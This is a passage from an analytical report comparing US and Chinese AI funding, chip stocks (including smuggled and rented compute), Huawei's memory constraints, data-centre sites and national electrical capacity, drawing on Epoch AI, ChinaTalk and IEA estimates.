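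The state still contributes substantially. It owns the telecoms, and its backing can get a data centre built when no private company would take the risk, though some state-backed capacity is idle. But most state money reaches AI compute through organisations whose capex a careful national total already includes.

### What start-ups raise

Private investment in AI in 2025 came to $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to Stanford HAI. The US total is 23 times China's, a far wider gap than other common comparisons show, but private investment is quite different from capex.

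The figures come from Quid, a data company, and cover private financing such as venture capital for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. They include the full amount when investors buy $40 billion of new shares in OpenAI, but exclude $40 billion that Alphabet spends on servers from its own profits. Start-ups use some of what they raise to rent compute, but they also pay salaries, buy other companies and keep cash for later years. Alibaba and Tencent, which own much of China's AI compute and develop leading models, can fund both without raising private investment.

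A few very large deals also dominate the American total. Investors worldwide made 28 deals of more than $1 billion in 2025, up from 15 in 2024, and private investment grew by 160% in the US and 32% in China. From 2013 to 2025, American AI companies raised $757.3 billion and Chinese ones $131.8 billion, a ratio of 5.7. The ratio of 23 reflects one exceptional year at OpenAI and its rivals more than a lasting difference between the two countries.

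Chinese fundraising has since jumped. Four developers (Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot) raised about 9 billion yuan in 2025 and 179 billion yuan in the first eight months of 2026, according to Rhodium figures in World Journal. The 2026 sum is about $27 billion, more than twice what Stanford counted for all Chinese AI companies combined in 2025. But part of it came from stock market listings and later share sales, and Stanford's private investment figure excludes public offerings. If Stanford keeps this definition, its figure will leave out a growing part of what Chinese AI developers raise.

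Chinese AI start-ups raised more than 300 billion yuan (about $44 billion) in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to Global Times' *China's computing card market projected to hit 1.44 trillion yuan by 2029*. The American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised about $172 billion in the first quarter of 2026 alone, according to PitchBook figures that Lee cites.

### Government guidance funds

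Stanford's figures also leave out Chinese government guidance funds, state venture capital funds meant to earn a return and support the government's industrial aims. The funds draw on tax revenue, land sales and contributions from state-owned companies and banks, according to Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*. Stanford HAI warns that private investment figures therefore understate China's AI funding, and cites an estimate that the funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

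That estimate comes from Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*. The money was hard to trace because only about a fifth of the funds' transactions with AI companies were direct. The rest went through other funds, some of which invested in further funds. The researchers used company registration records to follow the money through up to four layers of ownership, and found 9,623 AI companies that had received government money.

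They defined AI companies very broadly, as those whose registered business descriptions included terms such as "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", "big data", "robotics" or "automation". This classified about 1.4 million Chinese companies as AI companies. A factory-equipment maker that listed automation among its activities would qualify, though money invested in it may never have paid for an AI chip.

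The $184 billion was also spread over many years. If the funds invested nearly all of it in the decade to mid-2023, they averaged about $18 billion a year. Adding that to Stanford's $12.4 billion would lower the ratio of American to Chinese funding from 23 to about 9. Counting the guidance funds probably can't lower the ratio further, because the $184 billion already reflects a broad definition. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, assessed Chinese government spending in 2018 and judged that guidance funds put at most a few billion dollars a year into private companies' AI work, and that even this might be an overstatement.

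The funds may have become less important. Beraja and colleagues found that local and provincial governments set up an average of 238 a year from 2013 to 2018, but only 115 a year after 2019, as the economy slowed and rules tightened. More than 4,000 of the 9,623 companies also had private investors, and the government invested first in about 71% of those. The researchers suggest that direct government investment encourages private investors to follow, so the funds may matter more for the private money they attract than for the money they invest themselves.

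The American government awarded about $20.4 billion in AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, according to Stanford HAI. This is much less than the Chinese funds' $184 billion, but the two figures are hard to compare because the Chinese funds buy shares that they can later sell, while American agencies mostly pay for research and services. Neither figure measures purchases of compute.

### What the spending adds to economic growth

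The Forum found a much wider gap in AI's contribution to economic growth. It expected rising investment by the big American cloud providers to add nearly 1.3 percentage points to US GDP growth in 2026, and rising AI capex across all Chinese companies to add less than 0.4 points to China's. Yicai's *AI如何拉动中国经济？* (2026) gives a similar estimate for China of 0.3 to 0.5 points in 2025 and 2026.

These figures depend more on how much spending rises relative to the size of the economy than on the level of spending. Capital Group expects American companies' capex to increase by $366 billion in 2026, which is about 1.2% of an economy of roughly $30 trillion. Rhodium's estimate implies an increase of about 470 billion yuan in China, or 0.3% of an economy of roughly 140 trillion yuan. Both percentages are close to the Forum's. If American companies spent the same amount in 2027 as in 2026, their investment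 would add nothing to growth that year.

The match also suggests that the Forum did not subtract imports. GDP measures what a country produces, so statisticians add up spending on consumption, investment, government services and exports, then subtract imports. If an American company buys a $4 million rack of servers from a factory in Mexico, investment and imports both rise by $4 million, so the purchase adds nothing to American GDP. Installing the rack and constructing the building around it do add to GDP.

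Carpinelli and colleagues, economists at the Bank of Italy, measured how much American investment in computers, software and related equipment added to growth in 2025 after subtracting imports of technology goods. In the first quarter, this investment appeared to add more than 1 percentage point to annualised growth before the subtraction, and about 0.3 points after it. The net contribution was 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third. Over the nine months, technology investment accounted for about 20% of American growth. The investment bank Evercore ISI reached a similar result for the first half of the year, and estimated that the share would have been 70% without subtracting imports.

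Their method may subtract too much. Nvidia designs its chips in America and earns large profits on them, but foreign factories make them, and official statistics may not record all of that income as American exports. Statisticians may also misclassify some AI servers as parts instead of investment. The economists also used a broader measure, the output of technology industries, which includes sales of computing services as well as investment. By that measure, these industries accounted for about 40% of growth in the first half of 2025.

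These differences explain why published claims vary. Lu Ting, chief China economist at the bank Nomura, estimated that AI capex contributed about 0.8 percentage points to American growth in 2025, or nearly 40% of the total, according to Huxiu's *陆挺：AI驱动的全球经济新周期* (2026). He also found that AI-related goods made up 23% of American goods imports. A commentary in Caixin Global (2026) attributed nearly half of American growth in the first quarter of 2026 to AI capex. If imports offset half of the 1.3 points that the Forum expects for 2026, about 0.65 points would remain.

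China's contribution needs the same correction, but the data are poor. China imported $362 billion of chips and related components in the first seven months of 2026, 58% more than a year earlier, according to the Bank of Finland bulletin *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (BOFIT, 2026). Most of the increase came from higher prices, since the volume of integrated circuits rose only about 8%. Many of these chips go into phones and computers that China exports, so the total does not show how many are imported for Chinese data centres. A data centre full of Huawei chips should add more to Chinese GDP per yuan spent than one full of Nvidia chips, although Huawei has relied on foreign memory.

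China also gains from American spending. Lee reported that InnoLight, a Chinese company that makes optical parts for data-centre networks, more than tripled its overseas revenue to 39.6 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, while its revenue in mainland China grew by 7.7% to 2.2 billion yuan. The Forum's estimate of less than 0.4 points excludes these exports because it covers only investment by Chinese companies. Even so, Lu judged that AI was too small a part of the Chinese economy, and its benefits too unevenly spread, to make up for the decline in property.

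## Counts of AI chips owned, smuggled and rented

Spending totals don't measure how much computing capacity organisations get, so researchers count chips. A chip count isn't affected by exchange rates or Amazon's spending on warehouses, and it can include ByteDance and the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. But nobody publishes a full list of who owns or uses which chips, so every count combines records with estimates.

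### How researchers count

Most counts of AI chips start with the companies that sell them. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, whose chips provide the large majority of the world's AI compute. In an invented example, a company that earned $10 billion from a chip priced at $40,000 would have sold 250,000 of them. If each were 2.5 times as fast as an H100, they would add 625,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) to the world's stock.

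Epoch AI then divides the chips among their owners using company disclosures, analysts' estimates, capital spending and its own study of large data centres. It assigns chips to their owner rather than their user, so a server that Oracle owns and OpenAI rents counts as Oracle's.

Customs records offer a separate way to count chips. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory, so trade records can show where they go next, according to yam News' *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (2026). Epoch AI adds an estimate of China's own production. But trade data need careful interpretation. The American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?* (2025) gives the example of South Korea, one of the world's most important chipmakers, which imports more semiconductors from the United States than it exports there. An AI chip may also cross several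 borders, first as a part and then inside a server, before it is used.

No complete records exist of smuggled and rented chips, so researchers estimate their numbers with Monte Carlo simulations. They set a range of plausible values for each unknown quantity, and a computer picks a random value from each range and calculates the total, many thousands of times. The middle result is the median estimate, and the range that holds 90% of the results shows the uncertainty. The accuracy of both depends on how well the researchers chose the initial ranges.

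### What Chinese companies own and what reaches China

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and their share had fallen over time, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (6 April 2026). Google alone owned the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, roughly a quarter of the world total. The Chinese figure covers Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips bought by customers in mainland China. It leaves out rented chips, chips from Chinese designers other than Huawei, and smuggled chips, which Epoch AI added to its ownership data on 30 April.

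Epoch AI published a higher, customs-based estimate in October 2026. It estimated that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. That ratio of about seven to one is close to the 7.5 that Capital Group's figures give for capital spending in 2025. The similarity is partly a coincidence, because the customs figure covers four and a half years and counts chips by location rather than by who paid for them. It therefore leaves a Microsoft data centre in Europe out of the American share and a ByteDance project in Malaysia out of the Chinese one.

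The American share of new AI compute has grown. According to Epoch AI figures published in Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, the United States received 60–63% each year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. Over the whole period, China received about 18% of the world's AI chips but less than 10% of the compute, so the average chip in China was about half as fast as the average chip elsewhere.

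This trend looks worse for China than the capex figures, most of which show the ratio of American to Chinese spending level or falling in 2026. Some of the American gain may reflect a smaller share for countries other than China. Chips also arrive some time after companies commit the money, so a customs count that ends in June 2026 would miss much of what Chinese companies paid for that spring. But export controls would produce the same pattern, however much Chinese companies spent. The compute in AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so China has to add compute at that rate to keep its share.

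### How much compute was smuggled

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to about 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The 660,000 figure, the median estimate, is about 3% of the world's compute and a third of China's. At the top of the range, most of the compute in China would be smuggled.

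The estimate blends two calculations. The first starts with publicly alleged cases, which total nearly 300,000 H100e. It discounts them because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then scales up the result to account for undetected cases. Its median is about 530,000 H100e. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by the volume each handles, which gives about 700,000 H100e. Some of the same chips probably appear in the evidence for both calculations.

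The biggest unknown is what share of smuggling is detected, and the data on chips don't establish it. Epoch AI's central guess is 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

Epoch AI also estimates that smuggled compute tripled from 159,000 H100e in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. The number of smuggled chips rose by only about two-thirds, from 169,000 to 280,000. Most of the increase in compute came from newer, faster chips.

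Trade statistics give some independent evidence of smuggling. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. In the largest alleged case in Epoch AI's database, $2.5 billion of servers held about 141,000 H100e. At the same price, the $3.2 billion mismatch would buy about 180,000 H100e. That is below the low end of Epoch AI's range for all smuggling, as expected for a figure that covers only Malaysia.

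### ChinaTalk's count of everything China can use

In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026, Aqib Zakaria tried to add up all the compute available to Chinese companies, whoever owns it.

| Source of compute | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
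| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented outside China | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The figure for legal purchases is the most reliable, because the sellers are listed companies. Chinese companies legally bought about 2 million foreign chips, three-quarters of them H20s. Huawei made chips equivalent to about 700,000 H100s, more than three-quarters of the compute from Chinese-made chips. Alibaba's chip unit came next with the equivalent of about 70,000, then Cambricon, a specialist chip designer, with about 44,000.

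Zakaria's smuggling estimate starts from 140,000 chips for 2024, a median from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He counted each chip as one H100e and added a median of 312,000 H100e for 2025 from his own simulation. The same simulation had given 240,000 before news broke of one large alleged case. That news raised the median by 30%, so the estimate isn't very stable, though it still falls comfortably within Epoch AI's range.

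Rented compute is the largest and least certain item. Zakaria added up ranges for known projects, mainly a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance, along with Tencent and Alibaba projects elsewhere in Southeast Asia. He then multiplied the total to account for unreported compute. The four big American cloud companies would not tell him how much of their compute serves Chinese customers.

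*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* instead estimates lower and upper bounds, partly from the cloud capacity left after American AI labs have rented theirs. Its range is 670,000 to 9 million H100e, with the low end more likely if press reports are accurate. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, about a November 2026 US rule that caps such rentals, puts rented compute at 40% of China's total. Zakaria's own figures give 36%.

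Zakaria doubted that Chinese companies could use this compute for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. A reader objected in the comments that distance matters little and that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle. The reader is probably right about distance. During training, most data moves between chips in the same building, and a company in Beijing only has to send the training data and download the finished model.

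The 90% range for the total, 1.8–4.8 million, is probably too wide. Its low end is almost exactly the sum of the four estimates' low ends, and its high end is almost exactly the sum of their high ends. If the errors in the four estimates are unrelated, they are unlikely to all be in the same direction, so the range for the total should be narrower.

A day later, in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, Nick Corvino estimated how much compute China's AI industry would need to train its models and serve their users. He also arrived at 2.8 million H100e. He and Zakaria worked separately and compared notes only afterwards. Corvino called his method the less precise of the two and admitted to a good deal of guesswork. Both estimates are rough enough that they could easily have agreed by chance, but the match does make a total of, say, 10 million harder to believe.

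### Why the shares differ

Chinese companies have 5%, 10% or an eighth of the world's AI compute, depending on the estimate. ChinaTalk describes 2.8 million H100 equivalents, out of Epoch AI's world total of 20 million, as an eighth, but those figures give 14%, which is closer to a seventh.

Most of the disagreement between the estimates disappears when they cover the same chips. The table below adds up ChinaTalk's total source by source and compares it with the compute owned by the five large American hyperscalers, which hold 71% of the world total, or about 14.2 million H100e.

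| What counts as Chinese | Chinese compute (million H100e) | Share of world total | Ratio of American to Chinese compute | Absolute gap (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei chips | 1.2 | 6% | 12 | 13.0 |
| The same, plus other Chinese designers | 1.4 | 7% | 10 | 12.8 |
| The same, plus smuggled chips | 1.8 | 9% | 8 | 12.4 |
| The same, plus chips rented abroad | 2.8 | 14% | 5 | 11.4 |

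The top row covers the same chips as Epoch AI's "just over 5%" and gives nearly the same result. The third row covers all chips physically in China and comes close to the 10% from customs records, although the customs figure runs to mid-2026 and may miss some smuggled chips. So Epoch AI and ChinaTalk broadly agree on the number of chips and differ mainly on which ones to count.

As with spending, a broader count mainly changes the ratio, which falls from 12 to 5, while the absolute gap shrinks by only an eighth. Double counting slightly inflates both countries' totals in the last row, because Chinese companies rent some of their chips from Oracle and other American hyperscalers. But the American total leaves out owners such as CoreWeave and SpaceX.

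The third row best describes what China could still use if America cut off foreign cloud access. The last row, though uncertain, better describes what Chinese AI developers can use today.

### Official Chinese figures

Official Chinese sources give China a much larger share. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, has credited China with 39% of the world's "intelligent computing", the Chinese term for AI compute. A reader comment on Zakaria's article cited a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a million billion calculations a second).

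A total in petaflops means little without the precision, the number of bits a chip uses for each number, because chips calculate faster with shorter numbers. An H100 performs about 2 petaflops at 8 bits and about 1 at 16. The official total is quoted without a precision, so it could equal about 800,000 H100e at 8 bits or about 1.6 million at 16 bits.

The 8-bit rate has been used before. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* reported that a 24,000-petaflop data centre in Xinjiang was said to equal about 12,000 H100s, or 2 petaflops each. But at that rate the government's total would be 800,000 H100e, well below ChinaTalk's count of what Chinese companies have bought legally or made themselves. The 16-bit reading fits better because it falls between ChinaTalk's 1.4 million for legal and Chinese-made chips and its 1.8 million for all chips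 in the country. If that reading is right, the government's total is about 8% of the world's AI compute and supports the outside estimates.

The estimate of 1.6 million H100e for China is very hard to reconcile with CAICT's 39%. If 1.6 million H100e were 39% of the world total, that total would be about 4.1 million, less than Google alone owned. CAICT's share may come from an earlier year, when China's true share was higher, or it may use a different definition of intelligent computing. Either way, it's a poor guide to how China's AI compute compares with America's today.

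### What H100-equivalents leave out

All of these totals are based on peak arithmetic speed, which can greatly understate the H20's usefulness for running models. China bought roughly 1.5 million H20s, but they count as only 224,000 H100e because each has about 15% of an H100's speed. Nvidia gave the H20 unusually fast memory, however, and memory speed often limits how quickly a model can write an answer, because the chip has to read the model's data from memory again and again. Zakaria considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 for this work. If each H20 counted as one H100, China's legally bought chips would come to 1.7 million H100e instead of 460,000, and ChinaTalk's total would rise from 2.8 million to 4.1 million. These larger figures would apply only to running models, and the totals based on arithmetic speed are more accurate for training.

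The newest American chips have an even larger advantage when memory is counted. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) describes Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and the links between chips. The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model works as an agent on a very long text. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), one Nvidia GB300 equals eight H200s on this index, a far larger advantage than it has in 8-bit arithmetic. In mid-2026, Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300, made up about half of the world's peak compute but about 73% of the world's capacity for this kind of work. China can get Blackwell chips only by smuggling or renting them, so a count based on this index would probably show a wider gap than one in H100e, even with the H20s included.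 The index is also theoretical, and in a test with the Chinese model Kimi K3, GB300 chips delivered only about half the output it predicted.

Huawei's chip software is also much less mature than Nvidia's. Epoch AI reported that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (2025) added that Chinese-made chips had many defects and were scattered among many developers, which made it hard to gather enough of them for one large run. Nvidia won't service smuggled chips. None of the totals subtracts worn-out chips.

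Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued that weaker chips need not hold China back because AI is a "parallel computing problem" and Chinese companies could simply use four or ten times as many chips, according to ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*. This is partly true, and Huawei builds its systems on the same principle. Its next system is meant to link 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in a standard Nvidia rack. But chips working on one model have to exchange results constantly, and the more chips there are, the longer they wait for each other. Huawei also can't give thousands of chips full-speed connections to one another, so its system relies on software to keep most of the traffic between neighbouring chips. Using more chips would also require China to make enough of them.

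### Huawei's output and the memory shortage

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 5.9 million. The average Nvidia chip is nearly seven times as fast, so Nvidia's output equals 23 million H100 equivalents (H100e) and Huawei's 880,000, less than 4% of Nvidia's. Using the high end of Epoch AI's range for Huawei and the low end for Nvidia raises that figure to only 6%. Google's TPUs add to the American lead. Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter alone, more than twice what Huawei is likely to make all year.

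The immediate limit on Huawei's output of Ascend chips is the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. Three foreign companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, dominate the supply, and American export controls have kept their HBM from Chinese buyers since December 2024. Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks before then, enough for 1–2 million Ascend chips, but Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only starting to make HBM in quantity.

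The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is tight. Epoch AI estimates that only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips in Huawei's 2026 production use Chinese-made HBM. About 430,000 use the remaining foreign stock and HBM smuggled in 2025, and another 80,000 use other smuggled HBM. The other 750,000 instead use a slower kind of memory that China can make in volume. These chips are suited to processing a user's request but not to generating the reply.

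The shortage also affects what Chinese companies get for their money. If Huawei's best 2026 chip costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it offers less than a third as much peak arithmetic per dollar as Nvidia's $40,000 B300, but about the same memory speed per dollar. Huawei's chips may therefore be reasonable value for running models, but Chinese companies can't buy enough of them.

SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, expects the Chinese memory maker CXMT to raise its HBM capacity from 5,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that with Chinese-made HBM alone, Huawei would produce only about 1 million H100e in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output.

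In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte, so it produces nearly 200 times as much compute. By 2028 its memory advantage falls to 11 times, but its advantage in compute per gigabyte rises to 9 times as its chips improve, so it still produces about 100 times as much. More memory would therefore close only part of the gap. Epoch AI calculated that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as China could supply it in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would still produce only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia.

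## Data-centre sites and electrical capacity

AI chips need large buildings, heavy cooling equipment and a strong power supply, which are all hard to hide. Researchers can therefore estimate the compute at a single site from satellite images and compare countries by the electrical capacity of their data centres. The United States has less than twice as much of this capacity as China, a far smaller lead than it has in spending or chips.

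### How researchers estimate a single site

Most public estimates for single sites come from Epoch AI. According to its *Methodology*, researchers distinguish AI data centres from warehouses by their backup generators, substations and outdoor cooling equipment. Cooling is the most useful clue to a site's size, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. The researchers count the cooling units, measure their fans and use the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to estimate how much heat the units can remove. They then subtract an allowance for heat from lighting and power supplies to estimate IT power.

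Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers at a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, each with two 5.5-metre fans. Its model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, and the water flow in a permit document implies almost exactly the same figure. Most estimates are less precise. The true IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the estimate about 80% of the time, so a site listed at 170 MW probably has between 120 and 240 MW of IT power. Mistaking one kind of cooling for another causes larger errors. Epoch AI first took the equipment at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size.

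Permits help analysts catch such mistakes. American developers normally need an air-quality permit for diesel backup generators, and the permit documents show how many generators there are, their capacity and sometimes the building plans. Epoch AI lists regulatory filings among its evidence for several American sites but not for the two Chinese sites discussed here, so the Chinese estimates have less support.

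The researchers estimate a site's compute by dividing its IT power by the power each chip needs, including the chip's share of server and network power. They often don't know which chips a site uses, so they infer them from what its owner had bought about three months earlier. The site estimates are therefore not a fully independent check on the chip counts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to read the images, which makes the work harder to repeat.

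Even rough estimates of a site's capacity can show that claims about it are exaggerated. According to Tom's Hardware, satellite images in January 2026 suggested that Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Memphis, Tennessee, had only 350 MW of cooling, despite claims of 1 GW.

### Horinger, Ulanqab and Colossus 2

Huawei's Horinger campus, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, has about 170 MW of IT power and computing capacity equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Epoch AI judged that three of its AI buildings were running by August 2026, based partly on cars parked outside one building and on satellite images, where turning cooling fans show up as coloured smears.

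Epoch AI estimates that the equipment installed at Horinger needs 170 MW, but the buildings could support more. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* gives a combined capacity of 286 MW for the three running buildings and a fourth that was nearly ready, 304 MW for the substation and 230 MW for the backup generators. Epoch AI assumes that only 76% of the racks are in use, the rate reported for the surrounding district. Applying that rate to 286 MW gives 217 MW, almost exactly what Epoch AI expects once the fourth building opens in December 2026. If every rack in the three running buildings were full, Horinger would have about 107,000 H100e.

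The data-centre operator VNET runs a larger site at Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, with about 221 MW and 123,000 H100e. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* names ByteDance as the possible owner and user of the chips, but marks this as speculative. The latest detailed image is from May 2026, so the estimate excludes any building that opened later. Epoch AI expects the site to reach 700 MW and 388,000 H100e in the third quarter of 2027.

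Both sites are much smaller than Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimated the site's capacity at 946 MW and its compute at 1.11 million H100e in August 2026, nearly 14 times Horinger's compute. By late November, Epoch AI had raised its estimate to 1,246 MW and 1.48 million H100e, 18 times Horinger's compute.

The table uses the August figures for Colossus 2 and adds two older American sites, from Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* and *Google Omaha*.

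| Site | IT power (MW) | Compute (H100e) | H100e per MW | Estimated cost ($bn) | Cost per MW ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | 170 | 81,000 | 476 | 6.4 | 38 |
| VNET Ulanqab | 221 | 123,000 | 557 | 8.4 | 38 |
| Colossus 1 | 340 | 276,000 | 812 | 12.9 | 38 |
| Google Omaha | 237 | 199,000 | 840 | 9.0 | 38 |
| Colossus 2 | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,175 | 35.8 | 38 |

Colossus 2 gets 2.1 to 2.5 times as much compute per megawatt as the Chinese sites. SemiAnalysis, cited by Xataka, estimates that Nvidia's newest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as Huawei's, which matches the top of that range. The older American sites get only 1.5 to 1.8 times as much compute per megawatt as the Chinese sites, because many of their chips are older. Horinger and Ulanqab both use mainly Huawei's Ascend 910C, so the difference in efficiency between them probably comes more from Epoch AI's assumptions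 than from the equipment.

The efficiency gap may grow. Another building at Horinger, due in early 2028, will use Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips. Epoch AI's projections imply that it will add only about 270 H100e per megawatt, lowering the campus average to about 400. Epoch AI expects Google's Omaha site to reach nearly 2,300 H100e per megawatt by the third quarter of 2028. These figures measure peak arithmetic speed, which understates the performance of chips designed mainly for fast memory.

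### What the sites cost to build

Epoch AI estimates the cost of every site in the table by multiplying its IT power by a fixed $38 million per megawatt. This covers $26 million for servers and networking and $12 million for the building, land and utility works. Epoch AI acknowledges that real costs vary with the hardware, local wages and tax breaks.

The cost figures use a fixed price per megawatt, so they can't be used to judge whether China gets good value. Dividing cost by compute gives about $79,000 per H100e at Horinger, $68,000 at Ulanqab and $32,000 at Colossus 2. The Chinese figures are more than twice as high only because the Chinese sites get less compute from each megawatt.

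ChinaTalk compared a 400-megawatt site in each country, using separate prices for each, and found Chinese compute only about a third more expensive. Its construction costs work out to $6 million per megawatt of facility power in China and $10 million in the United States. Epoch AI's model uses $12 million per megawatt of IT power, or about $9.5 million per megawatt of facility power. That is close to ChinaTalk's American figure, so the model probably overstates the cost of Chinese sites. If Horinger cost two-thirds as much as a comparable American site, as ChinaTalk's figures suggest, the total would be about $4.4 billion instead of $6.4 billion.

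Moody's also found that Chinese companies pay much less per megawatt for buildings and cooling, according to Crowdfund Insider, which gives no figure. Regional governments lower the cost further with land, infrastructure subsidies, tax incentives and access to renewable power.

### National electrical capacity

The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects US data-centre capacity to grow from 52 GW at the end of 2025 to 100 GW in 2030, or about 14% a year, according to Caixin Global. It expects China's capacity to grow from 28 GW to 67 GW over the same period, or about 19% a year. Although China's capacity would grow faster in percentage terms, the US lead would widen from 24 GW to 33 GW and, at those rates, keep widening until about 2033.

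Axios (2026) reported a similar result for 2025 from the research firm Rystad Energy, which found that the United States had 42% of the world's installed data-centre capacity, double mainland China's share. The IEA's figure for China also includes Hong Kong.

The forecasts are hard to reconcile with company spending. The IEA expects the United States to add 48 GW in five years, about 1.2 times China's 39 GW. Yet by most estimates, American companies will spend four to eight times as much as Chinese ones in 2026. At Epoch AI's figure of about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, the $785 billion that Moody's expects six American hyperscalers to spend in 2026 would pay for 26 GW, more than half of the five-year American increase. At Foxconn's figure of $47 billion per gigawatt for the newest Nvidia systems, it would still pay for about 17 GW.

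Some of that money goes abroad, replaces old servers or buys warehouses. But the mismatch is large enough to suggest that the IEA's forecast for the US is cautious or that some of the equipment will have to wait for power. The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026) says that shortages of equipment and grid connections make faster growth less likely in the near term.

### Why the gap in power is smaller than the gap in money and chips

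The IEA counts all data centres, including the many that run websites, store company records or process payments. Its totals alone are therefore a poor measure of AI infrastructure, but chip counts allow a rough estimate of the AI share.

The United States had about 14 million H100 equivalents (H100e) of AI compute at the end of 2025, if its 72% share in Epoch AI's customs data applies to the world total of 20 million. China had 1.8 million, according to ChinaTalk's figures. The American chips would need 17 GW of IT power at the density of the older American sites, about 820 H100e per megawatt. The Chinese chips would need 3.6 GW at the density of the two sites in Inner Mongolia, about 500 H100e per megawatt. Adding cooling and losses at Epoch AI's default rates brings the totals to roughly 20 GW and 5 GW.

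| Measure, end of 2025 | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data-centre capacity (IEA) | 52 GW | 28 GW | 1.9 |
| Capacity for AI, including cooling (rough estimate) | 20 GW | 5 GW | 4 |
| Cost of that AI capacity at ChinaTalk's prices | $480bn | $83bn | 6 |
| AI compute | 14 million H100e | 1.8 million H100e | 8 |

By this estimate, AI uses about 40% of American data-centre capacity and less than 20% of Chinese capacity. Ordinary data centres use the rest, which is 32 GW in the US and 23 GW in China, a ratio of 1.4. Excluding them raises the US-China capacity ratio from 1.9 to about 4, so they are the largest single reason for the discrepancy.

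Lower Chinese prices explain most of the remaining difference in dollars. ChinaTalk puts the price per gigawatt of facility power at $24 billion in the United States and $16.5 billion in China, so four times the power costs the United States almost six times as much. This dollar ratio is close to the one in most estimates of capital spending, but that is partly a coincidence, because the table values equipment built up over several years and those estimates cover one year's spending. The ratio in compute is larger still because Chinese chips are less efficient and assumed cooling losses are higher in China.

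The estimate starts from the chip counts, so it can't confirm them. It shows only that the power, spending and chip figures are roughly consistent with each other. The Chinese AI total is probably somewhat above 5 GW, because Chinese companies bought many H20 chips, which do little computation for the power they use.

Growth in electricity use provides a partial check on the estimates of AI's share, 40% for the United States and under 20% for China. Spencer and Singh report that data centres worldwide used 17% more electricity in 2025, and AI-focused ones 50% more. If use by other data centres grew by 9%, the yearly rate that the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* projected for conventional servers, AI-focused data centres used about a quarter of the total. That falls between the two national estimates.

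### Idle data centres in China

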